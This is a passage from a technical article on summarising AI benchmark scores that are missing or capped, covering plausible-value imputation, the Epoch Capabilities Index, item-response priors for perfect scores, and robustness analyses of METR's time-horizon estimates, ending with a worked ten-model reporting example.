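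A small calculation shows why this works. Suppose pupils' true abilities are normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a test measures each ability with an independent normal error of variance 0.25. The raw results have a variance of 1.25, so their distribution is too wide. The best prediction of a pupil's ability is the raw result multiplied by $1/1.25 = 0.8$. These predictions have a variance of $0.64 \times 1.25 = 0.8$, so their distribution is too narrow. Given the raw result, a pupil's true ability still has a variance of 0.2. A plausible value adds a random draw with that variance to the best prediction, so plausible values have a variance of $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$, the same as the true abilities.

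| Value used for each pupil | Standard deviation | 95th percentile | Typical error for one pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0 |
| Raw test result | 1.12 | 1.84 | 0.50 |
| Best prediction | 0.89 | 1.47 | 0.45 |
| One plausible value | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.63 |

(The typical error is the root mean squared error.) Of the three estimates, the plausible value is the least accurate for an individual pupil, but it is the only one that gives the right 95th percentile. Analysts calculate the percentile for each set of draws and combine the results using Rubin's rules, as in any multiple imputation.

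The draws have to account for the groups that analysts will later compare. If two groups' mean abilities differ by 1 but the calculation above treats them as one population, their plausible values differ by only 0.8 on average, because each pupil's value is pulled 20% of the way towards the common mean. An analyst comparing open-weight models with proprietary ones would likewise need to include that distinction when imputing their scores.

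One could adapt BenchPress by adding a random error to each prediction on the logit scale before converting it back. Drawing these errors from the ones BenchPress makes when predicting hidden scores on similar benchmarks would be better than drawing them from a normal distribution, since the real errors have a long tail. Repeating the process would give several completed tables. The added errors would restore some of the missing spread but would not correct for withheld results.

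At least one newer tool, MatrixFormer, already estimates a distribution for each empty cell. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a neural network trained on more than a million artificial tables with gaps. It calculates the probability that the missing value falls in each of 5,000 narrow ranges, but fills in only the mean of this distribution. An analyst who wanted percentiles could draw from the distribution instead. The researchers tested the filled-in means on several tables, including BenchPress data, with mixed results against a simpler method. They left testing the distributions to future work, so nobody can yet be sure that draws from them would have the right spread.

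### Completing whole distributions

*N²-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to imputing percentiles directly. Each cell in its table contains the distribution of a model's scores on a task across different prompt wordings, rather than a single score. The data cover 15 open language models, the 57 subjects of MMLU and 100 prompt templates.

The method fills an empty cell by finding models that behaved similarly on other subjects and averaging those models' distributions for the missing subject. It measures similarity between whole distributions because two models with the same average can react very differently to a change of wording.

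The way a method averages neighbours affects the percentiles it fills in. Suppose one neighbour scores 60% with every prompt and another scores 80% with every prompt. A method based on the Wasserstein distance averages their percentiles, so it fills in a distribution with every result at 70%. A kernel method pools the two distributions, which puts half of the results at 60% and half at 80%. Both filled-in distributions have a mean of 70%, but the 90th percentile is 70% with the Wasserstein method and 80% with the kernel method. In one example from the paper's dataset of people's step counts, the true distribution had two peaks, and only the kernel method reproduced them.

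Chin and colleagues kept each cell of the language-model table with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70% and hid the rest. They compared the imputed and true distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between their cumulative curves. If this distance is 0.1, the imputed share of results below any given score is off by at most ten percentage points. This makes it a much better check on percentiles than the error of a single prediction. The distance shrank as more cells were kept, and they conclude that the method can recover the distributions even with 30% of the cells missing.

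That conclusion is about how one model's results vary with the prompt, whereas percentiles in a score table usually describe differences between models. The cells were also missing completely at random. In their other datasets, Chin and colleagues found that methods that work well with random gaps often perform poorly with more realistic ones, though nearest-neighbour methods were comparatively stable. Like predictive mean matching, neighbour-based methods need similar donors.

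### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI avoids filling in scores altogether. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general ability. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that each model has an ability $C_m$ and that each benchmark has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score, as a fraction, is

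$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, one more unit of ability raises the score to 73%. Moving from three units above the difficulty to four raises the score only from 95.3% to 98.2%, and the next unit adds 1.1 points. A benchmark that can no longer separate strong models therefore has little influence on their order, which is desirable.

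The software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of squared differences between actual and expected scores. In the paper, 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks filled about a fifth of the table. The sum includes only the filled cells. The software can still place a model that has scores only on hard benchmarks, because other models' scores link those benchmarks to easier ones.

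Selective publication can still bias an index that uses only observed scores. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk for its index and tries to limit it by running its own tests and including independent leaderboards, which report results whether good or bad. It also requires at least four benchmark scores per model.

Another weakness is that the paper's curve rises to 100%, although Ho and colleagues note that wrong answer keys can cap scores below that. If the ceiling is 94%, a perfect model and a very good one both score 94%. On a curve with a slope of 1, that score corresponds to an ability 2.75 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so the benchmark pulls the perfect model's estimate down.

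The curves can also predict missing scores, but filling in these predictions again narrows the spread. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions had an average $R^2$ of 0.81. If they behave as in the normal example, filling a column with them would shrink its standard deviation by about a tenth. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because Ho and colleagues fitted the curves to the same scores they used to calculate $R^2$. A single ability number also doesn't capture specialisation. Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and to fall short on GeoBench, a test that involves images.

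Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals with the index, which it scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These are some of its values from September 2026:

| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

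The intervals of the last three models overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain. Qwen3-Max's interval extends 14 points above its estimate but only three below, which a symmetric "plus or minus" based on a normal curve could not represent. The two models that define the scale are fixed points and have no interval. This probably explains part of why GPT-5.1, which is close to one of them, has a narrower interval than the three strongest models, which are well beyond both. The strongest models may also have fewer benchmarks left on which their scores are informative.

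Epoch AI uses a bell-shaped curve to forecast the index of the next leading model. It fits a straight line to past leaders in each of 500 resampled versions of the data and assumes that models scatter around each line according to a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal curve. It then pools the 500 distributions and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of the combined distribution. For early December 2026, the trend forecast is 168.8, with an interval from 165.2 to 175.0.

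A symmetric curve is easier to defend here than for raw scores, because the index has no upper limit. But the line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was fitted to only 13 models, too few to do much to confirm the assumed tails. Fitting a line to 13 points leaves 11 degrees of freedom. The 95th percentile of the t distribution is then 1.80 standard deviations above the line, compared with 1.64 for a normal curve.

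### Perfect scores and priors

An ability scale without a ceiling has difficulty with perfect scores. Item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, shows the problem most clearly. In its simplest form, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty 0 correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If it gets 50 equally hard questions right, the likelihood of that result is

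$$L(\theta) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}\right)^{50}.$$

This is 0.40 for an ability of 4, 0.88 for an ability of 6 and 0.98 for an ability of 8. It keeps rising towards 1, so no finite ability fits best.

A common way to get a number is to assume beforehand that abilities follow a normal distribution, called a prior. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the most probable ability after a perfect score is the solution of

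$$\frac{50}{1+e^{\theta}} = \frac{\theta}{\sigma^2}.$$

The left side is the upward pull of the 50 right answers, which weakens as $\theta$ grows. The right side is the prior's pull back towards zero. The result depends heavily on $\sigma$:

| Assumed prior | 49 of 50 right | 50 of 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | No finite estimate |
| Standard deviation 5 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Standard deviation 2 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
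| Standard deviation 1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

A model with an ability of 2.8 gets 94.4% of such questions right in the long run, and one with an ability of 3.9 gets 98.0%. Both estimates come from the same perfect score, so they differ only because of the assumed prior. The narrow prior, which gives 2.8, also lowers the estimate quite a lot. A model with that ability would get all 50 questions right in only about one attempt out of 18.

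The data do support a lower limit on ability, because any ability below 2.78 would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. In this respect a perfect score is like any other capped score. A prior fills in the unseen part above the limit, much as the normal curve does in a tobit model.

Adding harder questions helps more than choosing the prior carefully. Suppose the model also gets 10 out of 20 questions of difficulty 3 right. Without a prior, the best estimate is now 3.3. Priors with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give estimates of 2.9 and 3.2, so the difference between the two estimates shrinks from 1.1 to 0.3. The same effect improves the Epoch index when a model has scores on both saturated and difficult benchmarks.

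Its fitting method nonetheless contains something like a prior. Ho and colleagues add a penalty of strength 0.1 on the squared size of the parameters, which keeps the estimates finite. This should matter little for most models, but if a model had perfect scores on every benchmark it was tested on, the penalty would determine its estimated ability. For its separate software engineering and mathematics indices, Epoch AI guards against such cases by requiring each model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks.

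The same problem arises less obviously in BenchPress. The logit of 100% is infinite, so the software moves perfect scores slightly below 100% before transforming them. The size of this shift matters because the logit of 99% is 4.6, while the logit of 99.9% is 6.9. The shift also affects the column's mean and standard deviation, and through them the predictions for other models.

### Ability estimates from solved tasks

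Two models that solve every task get the same score, even if they solved the tasks differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts, the full records of how models solved the tasks, still contain information about ability. Using transcripts is an alternative to guessing ability above a benchmark's ceiling from the shape of a curve.

The researchers simulated saturation using older results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they used the models from the previous half-year as a reference group. Tasks that the three strongest reference models all solved formed the "saturated" set. The tested methods were given only correct solutions to these tasks and had to predict how new models would do on the remaining, harder ones. The researchers estimated the abilities to be predicted by fitting an item response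 model to the harder tasks.

Comparing solutions in pairs worked best. An AI judge read transcripts from two models and assessed which model seemed more capable. These assessments and the reference models' known abilities together gave a numerical estimate. Across 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, 5.3 times lower than the baseline's. Simpler methods, such as scoring one transcript at a time or measuring its length and style, had errors of 0.86 to 1.01 and were not significantly better than the baseline.

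The factor of 5.3 is less impressive than it sounds. The baseline gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, because a perfect score on the saturated tasks cannot distinguish between the new models. AI models have been improving, so this average is usually too low. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat. The factor is also a ratio of squared errors, so the typical error was only about 2.3 times smaller.

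Part of the useful information is in the models' reasoning. Hiding the reasoning raised the squared error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. This limits the method for many commercial models, because their developers do not consistently release full reasoning traces. In cybersecurity, hiding a model's tool commands and their results raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79, but in coding it made almost no difference.

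The method was less reliable in earlier periods. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a way the reference models had not. An imputation model fitted to older scores can fail for the same reason.

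## Time horizons near the limit of the task suite

Human working time is another scale with no upper limit. The nonprofit METR measures AI models' ability by their time horizons, and updates its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as it tests new models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours.

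Time horizons are a close analogy for normal imputation, though METR imputes nothing here and its curve is logistic rather than normal. The fitted success rate falls from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer, so one minus that rate has the form of a cumulative distribution, and the 80% horizon is that distribution's 20th percentile. An assumed curve determines that percentile, much as an assumed bell curve determines the percentiles of a completed column. METR and its critics have also published the effects of changing the curve, which nobody seems to have done for imputed benchmark scores.

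### A curve with two parameters

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the set of tasks behind the 2026 estimates. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to each model's results separately:

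$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task and $p(t)$ the model's chance of success. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$\text{horizon}(p) = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $h$ fixed at 12 hours, a modest change in the slope has these effects:

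| Success rate | Horizon with $\beta = 0.6$ | Horizon with $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121 hours | 68 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

The middle column is close to the fit for Opus 4.6, whose published 80% horizon was a little under 1.2 hours. Changing the slope leaves the 50% horizon the same but makes the 99% horizon almost seven times as long.

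Only two numbers describe the whole curve, so the horizons at different success rates cannot vary independently. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, around its 20% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, even if the model doesn't fail on them more often.

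The assumption of a logistic shape matters too. METR has also tried a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis, and a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% very slowly. If all three have the 50% and 80% horizons in the middle column above, they give:

| Curve | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 5.3 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Weibull | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 3.6 minutes | 8 seconds |
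| Cauchy | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 1 second | practically zero |

An analyst who knew the 50% and 80% horizons exactly would still know very little about the 99% horizon. METR does not publish one, and estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite contains. The estimate is plausible because a model with a true success rate of 99% would solve all 300 tasks about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). With fewer tasks, a perfect record could easily come from a model with a lower success rate.

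Broken tasks would be a problem even in a suite of that size. If 2% of the tasks are unsolvable or wrongly marked, no model can score above 98% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon is zero. This is the same problem as a benchmark ceiling below 100%, but here it makes the estimate useless.

### Failures on easy tasks

In March 2026 METR tested how much its results depended on choices like these. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting software, a penalty on large values of $\beta$ that made every curve too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

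The larger tests changed the fitted curve. Some versions kept the logistic shape but gave all models the same slope, or capped the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others used Weibull or Cauchy curves, minimised squared errors, or used local averages of the data instead of a fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

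Both changes have the same cause. AI models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or two, and the original fit gives these failures a great deal of weight. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. A failure on a task where the curve predicts 50% success adds $\ln 2$, or 0.7, to the total misfit. A failure where it predicts 99.9% adds $\ln 1000$, or 6.9. The software can reduce this cost by flattening the curve so that it predicts more failures on easy tasks. (Capping the chance of success at 99.5% limits the cost of any one failure on an easy task to $\ln 200$, or 5.3.)

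METR demonstrated the effect by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes and fitting the curve again. A model with this record would be strictly better than the real Opus 4.6, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours. By the formula above, the slope rose from about 0.6 to at least 0.9, and the implied 99% horizon rose from 20 seconds to nearly four minutes.

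So results on the easiest tasks in the suite moved the estimate for 12-hour tasks by a quarter. Imputation can have the same problem. When a regression is fitted to a whole column, a few very weak models can change its slope, which causes the most error among the strong models, where the missing scores often are.

METR tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the omitted family. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. It puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 8.4 hours. The original logistic, the Weibull curve and one of the local averages predicted almost as well. The test therefore rules out some curves, but several good ones remain, and they give different horizons.

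### When a model has passed most of the tasks

The 50% horizon $h$ was the only number that did not change in the table of slopes, but it changed a lot in METR's tests because the software has to estimate $h$ and $\beta$ together. How well it can separate them depends on the lengths of the tasks.

Suppose the results establish firmly that a model solves 70% of three-hour tasks but say little about the slope. Rearranging the formula gives

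$$h = 3\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Raising the slope from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the 50% horizon from 12.3 hours to 7.7 hours but raises the 80% horizon from 1.2 hours to 1.6 hours. For a weaker model that solves 50% of three-hour tasks, the fraction in brackets is 1, so the 50% horizon is 3 hours whatever the slope.

A 50% horizon is therefore robust as long as the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it, because the results then show directly where the success rate crosses one half. Once a model succeeds more than half the time on tasks of nearly every length, the crossing point lies at or beyond the edge of the data, and the estimate becomes an extrapolation. The 50% horizon of a weak model is like the median of a column with a few capped scores, which doesn't depend on an assumed distribution. For a strong model, it is more like the 95th percentile of a column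 with 16% of the scores capped, which does depend on one because it falls among the capped scores.

The suite has few tasks near its upper limit. According to METR, 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of those under timed conditions. The human times for the other 26 are estimates. Before METR expanded the suite in January 2026, it had just 14 tasks that long. The expansion reduced the upper uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon was 289 minutes on the old suite, with a 95% interval up to 1,268 minutes, or 4.4 times the estimate. On the new suite, the estimate was 320 minutes and the upper end was 729 minutes, or 2.3 times the estimate.

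Within weeks, that improvement was no longer enough to measure Opus 4.6 precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for the model, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the estimate literally. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. These results are clear evidence that the model is strong, but they leave very few tasks that could measure how strong it is.

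When a model's time horizon is near the limit of the task suite, a few tasks can change the estimate. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one where the success rate had risen from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of optimisation problem.

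These are some of the 50% horizons that METR's March analysis gives or implies for the same model:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published fit | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | 8.4 hours |
| Published curve, adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Published curve, public tasks left out | 7.2 hours |
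| Public tasks left out and human times adjusted | 5.3 hours |

All of the alternatives are lower than the published figure, while most of the 95% interval is above it. The interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples the tasks and the attempts, so it shows how much the estimate could vary with a different draw of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. But the bootstrap fits a logistic curve to every resample, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about whether that curve is the right choice. Multiple imputation has the same limitation when every round of draws comes from a normal distribution. Here, the interval happens to be wide enough to cover almost every alternative.

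By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It reported the model's 50% horizon as "at least" 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

"At least" 16 hours is better read as METR in effect marking its estimate as capped, because the suite can't be used to distinguish between values in this range. It is not a lower confidence limit, since the interval includes values well below 16. A more cautious lower limit is 8.5 hours. The upper limit of 55 hours needs at least as much caution, because no task in the suite took longer than 30 hours and the figure depends entirely on extrapolating the logistic curve.

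### Human times and failed attempts

Task lengths are themselves estimates, a problem that ordinary benchmarks do not have. METR compared different people's times on the same task and found that about 80% are within a factor of three of the task's true length. When nobody completed a task and an expert had to guess its length, 80% of the guesses are within a factor of four.

Errors of this size flatten the fitted curve, because some tasks listed as long are really short and some listed as short are really long. The longest listed task lengths are also likely to be overestimates, since a large positive error can put a task at the top of the range. Both effects make the 50% horizon too high for the strongest models.

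METR tried two corrections. The first lowered every task length above eight hours to exactly eight, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The second adds more noise to the lengths, measures how the horizon responds and extrapolates back to zero noise. It reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%. After this correction, the logistic versions and the Weibull curve nearly agreed, at between 6.8 and 7.9 hours. METR warns against relying on these numbers. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes changed nothing and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%, so the extrapolation is shaky.

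The human times also leave out capped values. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts at each task and ignores the failed ones. If somebody worked on a task for six hours without solving it, six hours is a capped time, because that person would have needed longer. Dropping it makes the task look shorter than it is.

Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours and a third gives up after 6. The geometric mean of the two successes is $\sqrt{2 \times 4}$, or 2.8 hours. Counting the third attempt as exactly 6 hours raises the mean to 3.6, which is still too low because the third person would have needed more than 6 hours. A tobit model for the logarithms of the times treats 6 hours as a lower limit. If the logarithms vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.78, METR's estimate, the best-fitting typical time is 4.3 hours, about half as long again as the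 2.8 hours METR's method would give. The median is 4 hours and doesn't require such a model, because percentiles below a cap do not depend on the values above it.

METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. If someone misreads the instructions and submits a wrong answer after an hour, that hour is a valid lower limit on how long the task takes, but it is weak evidence of the actual length. Treating all failures as capped times also assumes that people who stop after an hour would have been no slower than those who carry on. If people tend to give up when they are making no progress, even the corrected lengths are too short.

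ErnestScribbler (2026) applied this correction to METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. This is about as large as METR's correction for noise, but in the opposite direction. Including the uncertainty of the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

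The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's main result is that the best models' horizons grow exponentially, and the doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every horizon were really 40% longer than estimated, the trend would move up by about half a doubling and keep its slope. With the 131-day doubling time METR found for models since 2023, models would have reached any given horizon about two months earlier.

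Only errors that depend on the length of the task can change the slope. Suppose the best model's horizon grows from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If all the human times are half as long as they should be, the true growth is from 2 to 16 hours and the doubling time is still four months. If only the long tasks' times are half as long as they should be, the growth is from 1 to 16 hours, which is four doublings, or one every three months. ErnestScribbler describes how this could have happened. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, those people would have finished faster than ordinary professionals, and the long tasks would look shorter than they are. Testing this requires data that METR has not published. METR has a related worry, that the lengths of long tasks are mostly guesses and could all be wrong in the same direction.

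The choice of tasks can also change the slope. When METR moved to the larger suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The change in doubling time is larger than any ErnestScribbler found by treating the human times differently.

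A robust past trend also doesn't help choose between forecasts. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. Moss also states in the title that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, far more than the factor of two in METR's own tests.

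### Where longer tasks are not harder

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with the 228 tasks and results from 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$, called a spline, which may bend but can never go down:

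$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Each AI model has its own ability $\alpha$, but all models share the slope $\beta$ and the curve $f$. A more elaborate version lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so six attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks.

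The fitted curve $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, however long they take a person, so a small gain in ability can raise a model's 50% horizon from 2 to 30 minutes. Suppose $f$ rises by a quarter of a unit per doubling of task length in this range, and by one unit per doubling elsewhere. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, so $f$ rises by about one unit. Raising the horizon from 2 to 30 minutes then takes about as much additional ability as raising it from one hour to two.

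Equal multiples on METR's chart do not always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals for some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly models from the time of GPT-4.

Their curves predicted held-out results better than the logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures. The advantage is clear only in the pooled results, since the difference is within the margin of error for most individual AI models. The advantage is concentrated in the models affected by the flat stretch. For the strongest models, the straight and bent curves nearly coincide, so the spline does not show how long the leading models' horizons are.

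METR had earlier fitted a separate spline to each AI model's results, but this did not beat the simple logistic curve. METR gives the small number of tasks as one reason for keeping to two parameters. Nguyen and Fithian succeeded by sharing one spline among 26 models, which gave them enough data to estimate its shape. Sharing a shape across benchmarks could also help with a score table whose columns are too short for a flexible imputation model, if several benchmarks have similarly shaped distributions.

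One of their results unexpectedly supports METR. They rescaled the abilities $\alpha$ to fit METR's chart without first converting them into human time. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, and more closely than their own time horizons did. METR's straight line is wrong between 2 and 30 minutes, but a model's ability depends on its results on all the tasks, so a bend in that range hardly affects it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on these tasks. If so, comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the number of minutes given for each model.

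### Tasks longer than a day

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian warned that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond the existing tasks. A longer suite could contain another flat stretch or a steep one, and checks that assume a straight line would not detect either.

Cotra suggests that very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks. Fixing one bug is hard to divide among several people, but a month of software work usually splits into parts. If AI agents can manage the splitting, a three-month project may be barely harder than a one-month project, and difficulty would level off as projects get longer. But a project with many parts also has more places to fail. An agent that has a 95% chance of completing each of 20 necessary parts, and never goes back to repair a mistake, finishes the whole project only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). In that case, difficulty would keep rising with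 length.

If difficulty barely rises with task length over some range, models of nearly the same ability could have 50% horizons of a month and a year. Extrapolating to a horizon such as 66 hours, the top of Opus 4.6's interval, assumes that no such range begins just beyond the longest task in the suite.

On November 20, METR replaced some of this extrapolation with measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth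 of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

A work week is about 40 hours, so on the old suite that estimate would have been ten hours beyond the longest task and far above the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its results. The longer tasks show, as no choice of curve could have, that the leading models kept improving beyond what the old suite could measure and that the growth remained about exponential.

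Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. In the old suite, estimates were less accurate than measured times. If the new estimates are all too long or too short by a similar factor, the newest horizons are wrong by that factor. The apparent doubling time is then wrong too, though not by the same factor, because the older horizons are based mostly on shorter tasks that people completed.

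Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and appendices on estimating difficulty, on diagnostics for the time horizons and on a capability index, the MCI. As Nguyen and Fithian's comparison suggests, an index of ability is useful alongside a time horizon because it can rank models and track their progress without converting ability into hours. That conversion is the step most sensitive to a bend in the curve.

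In one of the open-ended tasks, AI models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model can therefore have a horizon of a week on tasks that a program can mark and still fail at work that depends on judgment, whatever its length. If a suite mixes both types, a model's 50% horizon depends on the proportion of each, just as the median of a benchmark column with two clusters depends on how many models are in each cluster.

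## Choosing and reporting a summary

An analyst with a patchy column of scores may be tempted to fill the gaps first and choose a summary afterwards. It is better to choose the summary first, because some summaries hardly depend on the missing scores. The evidence on missing and capped scores leads to this procedure:

1. Decide what the summary should describe: the scores themselves or the ability behind them, and only the models in the table or a wider group.
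2. Sort the gaps by cause. Mark capped scores as capped, and work out for each missing score whether somebody probably never ran the test, dropped it or kept the result private.
3. Calculate the summary twice, with every missing score first at its lowest and then at its highest plausible value. If the two results are close enough for the purpose, report them and stop.
4. If they are too far apart, impute the missing scores with a model that preserves this particular summary.
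5. Impute again with a second distribution that is also defensible, for example a bounded curve instead of a bell curve.
6. Report the range of results, next to the result without imputation.

The third step works for means, percentiles and shares because raising a score never lowers them. The standard deviation requires a few more trial values because it can be smallest when a missing score is somewhere in the middle.

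### A ten-model example

Suppose nine AI models score 71%, 78%, 84%, 88%, 91%, 93%, 96%, 100% and 100% on a test with a maximum score of 100%. A tenth model has no published score. It beats the model with 96% on several other benchmarks, so an analyst assumes its score $x$ would be between 96% and 100%.

The nine published scores add up to 801, which makes the mean of all ten

$$\frac{801 + x}{10}.$$

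This is between 89.7 and 90.1. The median of ten scores is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are 91 and 93 for any $x$ of 93 or more, so the median is 92 and the analyst doesn't need to know $x$. Leaving the model out would give a median of 91.

Normal imputation from the nine scores alone does worse than leaving the model out. The scores have a mean of 89 and a sample standard deviation of 9.9. About 13% of draws from a normal distribution with these values exceed 100, and only 11% land in the assumed range of 96 to 100. About two thirds are below 93, and each of those lowers the median. Over many draws, the median averages 90.6. A regression on the other benchmarks would produce better draws, but it could not improve the median, which is the same for every plausible value.

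The assumption about the tenth model may be wrong. Perhaps its developer ran the test and kept a poor result private. The next table shows what would change, using the interpolation rule that places the 75th percentile of ten scores at position 7.75:

| Missing score | Mean | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Share above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 to 100, as assumed | 89.7 to 90.1 | 92 | 96 to 99 | 100 | 60% |
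| 80 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 95.3 | 100 | 50% |
| 60 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 95.3 | 100 | 50% |
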